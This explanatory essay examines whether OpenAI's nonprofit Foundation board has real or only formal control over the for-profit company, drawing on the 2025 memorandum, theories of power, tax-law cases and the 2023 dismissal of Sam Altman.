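# How to tell whether OpenAI's nonprofit board really controls the company

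## OpenAI's two boards and the powers the nonprofit holds on paper

OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, consists of two organisations. The OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation") is a nonprofit with a charitable mission and no owners. OpenAI Group PBC ("the company") has shareholders, and it builds and sells the AI models. The Foundation's board of directors ("the nonprofit board") chooses every director of the company and can remove any of them. This is formal control, meaning the legal right to decide or to replace those who decide. People who follow OpenAI disagree about whether formal control changes what the company does, partly because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

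### From a nonprofit to a company with shareholders

OpenAI filed its founding certificate in Delaware on 8 December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the charitable purpose in the articles of incorporation as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by legal advocates and former OpenAI staff against the later restructuring. It interprets the documents as an opponent, but it cites the filings paragraph by paragraph.

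OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to fund larger research and deployment, according to its *Our structure* page. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the charitable mission above all else. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says the nonprofit had management-level control, so in principle it could decide any question about the business. The board that dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 held this earlier, broader power.

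In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. Under the plan, a new for-profit would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder. In May 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for a change, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control.

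The restructuring, which lawyers call a recapitalization, closed on 28 October 2025. It removed the profit caps and exchanged every holder's old ownership claims for ordinary stock. At closing the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed where the public might need caution. The stake has since grown, and Not For Private Gain (2026) put it at nearly $200 billion in September. In December The New York Times reported a tax filing that listed $167 billion in assets, including the stake. That makes the Foundation the largest charity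 in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026).

The new company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must by default balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders can sue if they don't. Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with loyalty and care for someone other than themselves, and the company's form affects whom they owe it to. Foundation directors owe this duty to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. Company directors owe it to a mix of interests that includes investors', and anyone who sits on both boards owes both duties.

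State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General (2025) set his terms in an agreement with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025 ("the memorandum"). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries (here, all of humanity), had opened her own review on 9 October 2024 and hired independent counsel and a financial adviser. Both states can hold OpenAI to much the same promises, because the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) match California's on every power that matters here: choosing and removing directors, putting the mission first on safety, halting a model, and getting access to the company's research and staff.

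### What the nonprofit board can start

The Foundation's control comes from Class N common stock, a separate class of shares that carries the right to appoint the company's directors, and not from its 26% stake. New investors can dilute that stake without affecting the right to appoint directors. The right lasts as long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, and under paragraph 2 of the memorandum only the nonprofit board can decide to give them up.

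Paragraph 2 gives the Foundation the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors of the company, but only "the power and authority", without "sole", to remove them. Not For Private Gain reads the company's certificate of incorporation as also letting shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board, or three directors on a board of nine, in any twelve months.

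The Foundation alone could not block a vote to remove a director, because its 26% stake is less than the third it would need. But if each share carries one vote, the other holders would have needed about nine-tenths of the remaining stock at closing to remove a director over its opposition, and they could not have reached that without Microsoft. Investors therefore have a slow and awkward way to punish a director they find too devoted to the mission, but they cannot install their own because the Foundation would choose the replacement.

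The broadest power the nonprofit board can use by itself is appointing and removing the company's directors. It needs no proposal from management and no stated cause, but it gives the Foundation only indirect control over how the company is run. Nothing in the memorandum lets the Foundation hire or dismiss the company's chief executive, set a budget or cancel a product. To get any of these done against the will of the company's board, the Foundation would have to replace directors until a majority was willing to act.

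Paragraph 13 of the memorandum contains the other power of this kind, which gets much less attention. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably requires for its mission, including AI models, advanced research, intellectual property and the company's employees. If the two sides cannot agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

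On its face, this would let the nonprofit board demand engineers and model access for a safety staff of its own, but both sides must act reasonably, and access to research must preserve the value of the intellectual property. The clause covers what the Foundation receives for its own work and doesn't give it a right to direct how the company spends the rest of its money. The Support and Services Agreement, the contract that spells out the details, was still unpublished in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

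### What the nonprofit board can only refuse

The remaining powers depend on the company wanting to do something first. Under paragraph 7 the company needs the Foundation's prior written approval for six kinds of action:

- amending its corporate governance guidelines
- changing the article of its charter that states the mission
- selling material assets, or agreeing to a merger or similar deal that the charter treats as a liquidation
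- issuing more Class N stock
- creating other shares that vote on directors, with exceptions for a class called Class B
- amending its charter or bylaws in ways that fall disproportionately on the Class N holder

Most of these powers protect the Foundation's own position, which is useful, particularly for a company that may sell shares to the public in 2027. But apart from large sales and mergers, the list doesn't cover ordinary business decisions. Management can launch a product, sign a customer, raise prices or lobby a legislature without asking the Foundation.

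Safety is the exception. Paragraph 9 requires a contract that gives the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee ("the safety committee") "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The committee's remit covers model development as well as deployment, so the right should apply to some decisions made long before a release. The right's scope is hard to establish from outside because the memorandum defines the right partly by "current practice" before the restructuring and partly by a board resolution of 15 September 2024. OpenAI had published neither the resolution nor the contract by September 2026.

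Paragraph 11 is more concrete. It lets the committee order the company to reduce a risk, including by stopping a model's release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds allow the release. Those thresholds are the levels of dangerous capability at which OpenAI's own safety rules call for extra safeguards. The committee can therefore apply its own judgement instead of only checking whether management has followed rules that management drafted.

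This is also the refusal power that comes closest to letting the nonprofit initiate action, because the committee can order the company to add a safeguard. The memorandum requires the committee to keep this authority, but the Foundation only has to give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

Paragraph 8 differs in that it binds the company's directors instead of giving the Foundation a power to exercise. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This gives them a complete legal answer to investors angry about a vote to delay a profitable model, and it bars them from citing revenue as a reason to release one. Not For Private Gain regards this rule as a foundation for the other safety powers but faults it for not explicitly covering matters such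 as lobbying, where money and mission might also conflict. The rule's effect therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it decides that.

The nonprofit has lost the general authority over the business that it held under the 2019 structure. It can still veto decisions in one domain and replace the people in charge, which is much more power than the December 2024 plan would have left it. OpenAI describes the result as continuity, with the Foundation still in control. Not For Private Gain calls it a significant downgrade but also a meaningful improvement on the original proposal. Both descriptions fit the documents, depending on which earlier version the result is compared with.

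### Who sits on the boards

The Foundation has eleven directors, by the count in *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026. Nine of them also sit on the company's board:

- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards
- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Adam D'Angelo
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Adebayo Ogunlesi
- Nicole Seligman
- David Vélez, the founder and head of the digital bank Nubank
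- Robin Vince, the head of the bank BNY

ABC Color's *OpenAI integra al colombiano David Vélez, fundador de Nubank, en su junta* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that Vélez would join the boards of both the business and the nonprofit. Vince joined both boards at the same time. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with the possible stock market listing.

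Two directors sit only on the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety committee, and paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair from sitting on the company's board. He may attend that board's meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly receive, but he cannot vote. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the nonprofit board and the safety committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he too would be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

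In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. At least one director has therefore publicly taken a position that could bring him into conflict with management.

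His appointment met the deadline in paragraph 14, which required that within a year "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit board. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to that role, which sounds like an existing director leaving the company's board, but it added a newcomer instead. It had already added two directors who sit on both boards. Delaware's condition requires only two directors outside the company's board, and even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* treats California's requirement as met. Still, nine people now sit on both boards, up from the eight at the restructuring in a list of directors published at the time by the newsletter Obsolete.

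The vote count makes it hard for the nonprofit board to act independently. Suppose that a simple majority decides on each board, that everyone votes, and that each person votes the same way in both roles. The nonprofit board then needs six votes to oppose the company's board, and the two outsiders supply two. The other four must come from the nine shared directors, so the nonprofit board can overrule the company's board only when the company's board has split five to four. The two outsiders should have more influence on the safety committee, which Kolter chairs and where Christiano has a seat.

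That calculation is weakest in its assumption that shared directors vote the same way on both boards. Under the law, they should vote differently when their duties differ, and paragraph 21 requires annual training on how to keep the duties apart. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". Todor Markov, a former employee whom Obsolete cited in October 2025, thought the directors' duty to the mission somewhat mitigated the problem because the attorneys general can enforce it.

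Critics reply that the shared directors also have business ties. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain, and Taylor heads Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board judge whether an outside interest compromises one of its members. A customer relationship doesn't show how a director will vote, but it makes the label "independent" weak evidence of a willingness to oppose management.

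Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and remove would chiefly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Class N stock could then shield management from investors without restraining management on the public's behalf.

Neither OpenAI nor its critics dispute that the Foundation holds these powers. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain marked the power over directors as "compliant" and treated the use of that power as a separate matter. It is still unclear whether the nonprofit board uses its powers, and whether the company behaves differently because the board might use them.

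## What counts as control, and what makes a test of it informative

The Foundation's legal powers give it formal control of the company. It has real control only if its board's wishes change what the company does when the board and management disagree. One way to test this is to compare two cases in which management wants to launch a product, one where the board supports the launch and one where it opposes it. If the launch goes ahead in both cases, the board's control over launches is nominal, even if its legal rights are complete.

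### A difference between two probabilities

This definition adapts one from political science. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B "would not otherwise do". He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A police officer who makes traffic turn at a junction where it normally goes straight does have power over the drivers.

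Dahl measured A's power over B as the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A does not. In his example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so the teacher's power is 0.98. If the teacher only mentions the book politely and the chance stays at 1%, the teacher's power by that means is zero.

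The same subtraction works for a board. Suppose management plans to release a model in June, and the chance of a June release is 95% if the board is content. If the board's opposition lowers the chance only to 90%, its control over the release is 0.05. If opposition lowers it to 10%, its control is 0.85. Dahl compared what A does, but this version compares what the board wants, because managers who expect a refusal may drop a plan before the board acts.

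Dahl also thought that a claim about power is not very informative unless it specifies which actions the power covers. A board could score 0.85 on model releases and zero on advertising. The memorandum makes such a split likely at OpenAI, since it gives the nonprofit board a veto on safety issues and leaves most commercial decisions to management.

It also matters who proposed a decision first. Dahl described a corporation whose president announces policies that the top officials obey at once, but every one of those policies is found to have come from the head of the sales department. Likewise, a resolution by OpenAI's safety committee to halt a model would be little evidence of control if management had asked for the halt a week earlier.

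### Influence, agreement and ownership

The difference between influence and control matters for a board and its managers, although Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably. A board has influence when it persuades managers who were free to refuse, and a respected adviser with no legal rights can have a lot of it. A board has control when it can get its way even if persuasion fails. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* sets Dahl's definition beside an older one by the sociologist Max Weber that includes this ability, under which people have power if they can realise their will "even against the resistance of others".

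Agreement is easy to mistake for control. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions followed their votes. This method had a flaw, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator with no opinions who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would rank at the top. Using board minutes to measure control has the same flaw. If the company did everything the nonprofit board voted for, the board may be powerful, or it may have voted for whatever the company was about to do.

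Ownership usually brings control. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the typical startup backed by venture capital, where investors often hold most of the votes. Through the board, they can hire and fire senior managers and approve the budget. OpenAI has separated ownership from control, so the size of the Foundation's stake is poor evidence for or against its control of the company.

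The legal scholars Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur call nonprofit control illusory in hybrid structures like OpenAI's (*Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Their main evidence is the reversal of Altman's dismissal in November 2023. That episode tested only the board's power to fire the CEO, on one occasion, under OpenAI's earlier structure.

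### Why the better informed side often decides

A board can hold every legal right while its managers effectively control most decisions because they know more. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model of how this happens. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. One of their examples is a board of directors and its management.

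In the model, a principal (here the board) and an agent (management) face several projects that look identical until someone studies them. Each can put effort into learning what the projects would bring. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. At least one project is so harmful that neither would choose without this information.

A principal who has learned the facts picks her favourite project and overrules the agent if he proposed another. A principal who has not learned them could pick at random and risk disaster, or do nothing and gain nothing. The agent's proposal is on average worth something to her, so she approves it. The agent then has real authority without any right to decide. The principal's expected payoff is

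*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

*B* is the value to her of her preferred project, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort to learn. *α*, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence, is the fraction of *B* she can expect from the agent's preferred project, and it is close to 1 when the two want nearly the same things. The first part of the formula covers the cases she decides, and the second covers the cases he decides.

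A powerful board might appear to do very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose management learns the facts 90% of the time and the board 10% of the time, and the two prefer the same project in half of all cases. The board then decides the 10% of cases in which it knows the facts, management decides 81%, and in the remaining 9% neither knows enough to act. An outsider sees the board overrule management only when both are informed and they disagree, which happens in 4.5% of cases (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5). If the board had the same legal rights but learned the facts 80% of the time, that figure would rise to 36%.

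Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrulings as one way to measure real authority, with a correction for proposals that agents never make because they expect to be overruled. They also identify conditions that leave a principal uninformed. She may have too much to supervise. The decision may be urgent, in which case she investigates briefly or, if she trusts the agent enough, not at all. When several principals share the benefit of checking, each may leave the work to the others. All of these conditions apply to the nonprofit board if it has to judge a model shortly before a planned release, since it has eleven members and several of them run other organisations.

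The agent also chooses what to pass on. In the model, if their aims differ enough, an agent gains by keeping information from a principal who can overrule him. The principal therefore has the least information in the disputes where she needs it most. The memorandum gives Kolter the right to receive what the company's directors regularly receive, and gives the Foundation the right to call on the company's models and employees for its own work. This problem makes both provisions more important than they look.

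The nine directors who sit on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards should be far better informed than an ordinary charity's board, since they see the company's business from inside. But their company seats also give them duties to investors and regular contact with management, which may bring their aims closer to management's. The overlap could therefore leave the nonprofit's board well informed but without reasons to disagree with management.

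A principal may also have real authority and rarely use it. Constant overruling discourages an agent from looking for good projects, so a patient principal may prefer a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. And if the agent can start a project without permission and the principal can only stop it afterwards at some loss, she will let small disagreements pass. Outsiders therefore learn very little about a board's control from the fact that it never interferes in minor decisions. They would learn much more if it opposed management on something large and lost.

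### How tax law has tested control

The same question has come up in American law when charities go into business with investors. Under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, a charity is exempt from federal income tax only if it operates exclusively for charitable purposes. In the 1990s, some nonprofit hospitals that needed money put their buildings and equipment into joint companies with for-profit chains. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had to decide whether the nonprofits were still charities.

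The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) illustrates control with two hypothetical hospitals. *Update on Health Care Joint Venture Arrangements*, a 2000 IRS training text by Salins and Friedlander, explains how they differ. The nonprofit that keeps its exemption appoints three of the joint company's five directors. The company's governing documents put charitable purposes above profit, and an unrelated firm manages the hospital under a five-year contract that can be renewed only if the company agrees.

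The nonprofit that loses its exemption appoints three of the six directors, so it can block decisions but cannot make them alone. The governing documents mention no charitable purpose. A subsidiary of the for-profit partner manages the hospital and can renew its own contract indefinitely. The chief executive and finance chief used to work for the for-profit partner, and the nonprofit's directors would rely mainly on them for information. Salins and Friedlander doubted that changing any one term would fix the arrangement, partly because the manager would still influence which issues reached the board. Aghion and Tirole modeled the same concern mathematically.

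The Tax Court applied similar reasoning to a real surgery centre in *Redlands Surgical Services* (1999). A nonprofit held 46% of the partnership that controlled the centre, and a for-profit company held 54%. The for-profit's subsidiary had a 15-year management contract, which it alone could choose to extend by ten years. The two partners had equal votes, and the nonprofit had blocked several proposals to expand what the centre did. The court still found that the nonprofit had given up effective control, because blocking expansions gave it no say in how the manager ran the existing business. The Ninth Circuit adopted that finding on appeal in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2001). A record of successful vetoes therefore shows control over the matters vetoed, but may not show control over anything else.

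The closest parallel to OpenAI is St. David's, a nonprofit hospital group in Austin, Texas, that pooled its facilities in 1996 with HCA, a for-profit chain of 180 hospitals. The IRS withdrew St. David's tax exemption, St. David's sued for a refund, and a district court ruled in its favour without a trial. The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where Judge Emilio Garza wrote in *St. David's Health Care System versus United States of America* (2003) that courts should presume an organisation serves private profit if for-profit interests have "either formal or effective control".

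St. David's had strong rights on paper. It appointed half of the partnership's board and could block any proposal there. It could cancel the manager's contract if the manager endangered St. David's tax exemption, and it could dismiss the partnership's chief executive without HCA's consent. That last power is more direct than any the memorandum gives the Foundation over Altman.

Garza considered an occasion when St. David's could have used that last power. The partnership agreement required the chief executive to give the board a yearly report on the amount of charity care. Apparently there was no such report for 1996, or for any other year until the IRS began its audit. St. David's did not claim to have punished the chief executive for this. Garza reasoned that if the hospital could not enforce a clause that dealt directly with charity care, there was serious doubt that it could make the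 partnership put charity first.

He was also sceptical of the power to dissolve the partnership. Dissolution would have barred both partners from competing in Austin for two years. HCA would still have had hospitals across the country, but St. David's operated only in Austin and would in effect have ceased to exist, so HCA had little reason to take the threat seriously. The Foundation has a milder version of this problem, because much of its wealth is company stock and using its powers drastically could make it poorer.

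The Fifth Circuit found a genuine factual dispute about whether St. David's had lost control, so it set aside the ruling in the hospital's favour and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding the question. The neglected reports gave reason for doubt because the hospital had a clear occasion to act and apparently did nothing. An unused power is much weaker evidence of lost control when nobody can point to such an occasion.

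On paper, the Foundation has more control than St. David's did, since it appoints all of the company's directors and the company must put the mission first on safety. But these were tax cases in which the charity had to prove that it qualified, and their standards do not settle who controls OpenAI. They are useful because the judges considered more than formal powers. They also asked who managed the business from day to day, who supplied the board's information, and whether the charity could bear the consequences of carrying out its threats.

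### Four conditions

An event at OpenAI is good evidence of real control if the interests of the board and management diverged, the board caused the outcome, the company lost something as a result, and the outcome lasted.

Requiring divergence excludes Dahl's chameleon, who appears powerful only because he takes the position he expects to win. It requires evidence that management wanted the opposite of what the board decided, preferably from before the board acted, such as a launch date, a signed contract or an internal objection. If the engineers had already asked for more time, the board's approval of a delay doesn't show who would have won a dispute.

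Attribution means showing that the board, rather than management, staff, investors or a government, caused an outcome. Following Dahl's point about timing, it helps to show that the board's decision came before the change of plan. Testimony from someone who saw the original plan is stronger evidence. A company statement crediting the board is weaker, because a company overseen by two attorneys general benefits from appearing well supervised.

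Managers who hold all the real power can still give way to the board on small things, and they have a reason to, since small concessions keep regulators and employees content. Giving way is stronger evidence of board control when it means losing a customer, forgoing revenue or giving a rival a head start, because that is harder to explain as courtesy.

If investors or employees reverse a board decision within days, that shows they had the final say. But a decision doesn't have to stand for any fixed length of time to count as lasting. A three-week delay can count if the board demanded a three-week test and the company completed it. A decision is lasting if its opponents had the time and means to undo it and the board's terms still held.

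The clearest example of all four conditions would be a costly and lasting override, in which the nonprofit board made a decision that management opposed and the decision took effect. Most real events will clearly meet only some of the conditions, so it helps to have a way of grading them.

### How far one event should change an opinion

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if control is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if control is nominal. Multiplying the prior odds that control is real by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence, so a ratio of 1 gives no reason to change one's mind.

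The table compares two invented events. In the first, the board blocks a lucrative launch that management wanted, and the block holds. Even a powerful board would seldom do this, so the assumed probability over some period is 0.20 if control is real and 0.01 if it is nominal. In the second, the company delays a release that its staff and customers already thought premature. That is likely whoever is in charge, so the assumed probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. The last two columns show how likely real control should seem after each event to a reader who began undecided and to one who began sceptical.

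| Event | If control is real | If control is nominal | Likelihood ratio | Belief in real control, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted, costly override | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 95% | 83% |
| Popular delay | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 23% |

The delay is three times as likely as the override under a powerful board, but it is much weaker evidence of control because it is also likely under a powerless board. It would take 17 independent delays to provide as much evidence as one override. In practice the delays would not be independent, because one cautious management team could produce them all.

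Even a striking event can be weak evidence of board control if outsiders can't tell who caused it. Suppose management sometimes cancels a launch for its own reasons and lets the board take the credit, with a probability of 0.09 whether or not the board has real control. If outsiders can't distinguish these cancellations from the board's own, the probability of seeing one rises from 0.20 to 0.29 under real control and from 0.01 to 0.10 under nominal control, so the ratio falls from 20 to 2.9.

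Nobody has the data to estimate such probabilities for OpenAI, and control also comes in degrees and varies by subject. The method is still useful because it requires us to ask how likely an event would have been if the board had no real power, a question that is easy to skip.

### A board that always agrees

The difficult case for this approach is a board that never opposes management, and so never overrides it, because it chose managers who share its aims. The company does what the board wants, partly because of whom the board picked, so it would be odd to say that the board lacks control. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment as one way a principal can bring an agent's aims closer to her own.

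We can still apply the original test by imagining that the same managers are in place but the board comes to want something else. If the board could then get its way by instructing or replacing them, it has real control that it isn't using now. If the managers would carry on as before, the board made one effective choice in the past but has no control now.

Outsiders cannot observe that hypothetical, and the same harmony could arise because managers help choose directors who agree with them. The Tax Court faced this problem in *Redlands*. The nonprofit said that neither partner had ever invoked the arbitration clause in their agreement. The judge replied that it was impossible to tell from the record whether the partners had avoided conflict because their purposes were closely aligned or for some other reason.

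Only two of the Foundation's eleven present directors, Altman and D'Angelo, were already on the board in November 2023, according to Fan and Nguyen's list. The other nine joined when Altman was already chief executive. The board's defenders can therefore say that it kept a chief executive who shares its aims, but not that most of its members first chose him. Keeping a chief executive can also be a real choice, if the directors considered alternatives and could have replaced him.

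Shared aims have another drawback in Aghion and Tirole's model. The more a principal trusts an agent, the less she gains from checking his proposals, so she checks less. Suppose the agent is informed 90% of the time and the difficulty of each extra bit of checking rises in proportion to how much she already does. Raising congruence, the model's measure of shared aims, from 0.5 to 0.95 then cuts her checking by about three-quarters. A board that began with like-minded managers would be slow to notice if their aims later diverged, for instance as the company's value grew.

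Years of unanimous votes provide little evidence about whether the board controls the company, because a board that chose its managers well and a board that defers to them would both vote that way. Records of how the board chose its managers would be more useful, especially any sign that it had rejected a candidate whom management preferred.

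## Dismissing the chief executive: November 2023

The nonprofit board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and had agreed to take him back by the following Tuesday. Under the 2019 structure, the board could dismiss the chief executive directly, which it cannot do today.

### From the firing to the return

Two of the board's six members were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of a security research centre at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. If the decision required a simple majority, all four had to vote for it.

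OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, that this had hindered the board's work, and that the directors had lost confidence in him. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman lost his board seat and quit the company in protest. The directors refused to give specific reasons for the firing, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*.

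Murati soon began working to bring Altman back. On Sunday Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, took over from her as interim chief executive. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account of the leadership changes.

That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever described the talks under oath in October 2025, in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competing AI business. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

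By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted the directors to resign and reinstate Altman. Sutskever signed too, which left only D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley holding out. The signatories wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and that Microsoft had assured all employees of jobs (Data Center Dynamics, *Majority of OpenAI employees say they'll quit and join Microsoft*). Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, was also recruiting OpenAI staff, according to Jones (2023) in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*.

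Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that he had not demanded Altman's return. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that he said he had tried to stabilise OpenAI and had prepared to hire Altman and his colleagues if necessary. One of Musk's lawyers argued that Nadella had been instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. Whatever Nadella intended, the promise of jobs made it less risky for employees to carry out their threat to leave. Other investors were also pressing for Altman's return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

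Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-head of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not initially rejoin the board. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. Altman wrote in messages to staff, published as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers.

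### What the directors knew

Most of the people involved gave sworn accounts at the trial. They agreed on much of what happened, though nearly all of them had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Altman his reputation and his job. Sutskever and Murati had started their own AI companies, and Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

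Toner testified by video that the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on any single cause, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. One of her examples was that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

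McCauley said OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she also described growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit business. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal without information approves whatever the agent proposes. These directors believed they were in that position, so they tried to replace the chief executive.

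Much of the outside directors' evidence came from inside management. At their request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo only to the outside directors, by disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

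Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He said in his deposition that he was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors left in quick succession. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman throughout that year, but by Sutskever's account it lacked the votes for most of that time.

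He also conceded that he had not spoken to several of the people named in the memo, including some he had suggested the board interview, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

Murati's testimony partly supported each side. She said Altman was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her and others. But according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she had wanted him to remain chief executive, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and had feared that OpenAI would fall apart. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings". He testified that the firing was "an incredible betrayal" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman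 Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

An outside law firm, WilmerHale, had examined the same events much earlier. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of its findings, which gave something to each side:

- The board's public statement accurately described its decision and its reasons.
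- The cause was a breakdown of trust. Concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors and customers did not drive the decision.
- The directors acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, so they had an interest in a finding that did not undermine it. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI released the summary.

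The finding on safety fits the directors' testimony fairly well. They said that they could not rely on what Altman told them, and a board in that position can't oversee safety or anything else. They did not say that they fired him to stop a particular model. The phrase about mandated removal matters less, because a board can replace its chief executive without being required to. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities. He said a board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

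### The dismissal against the four conditions

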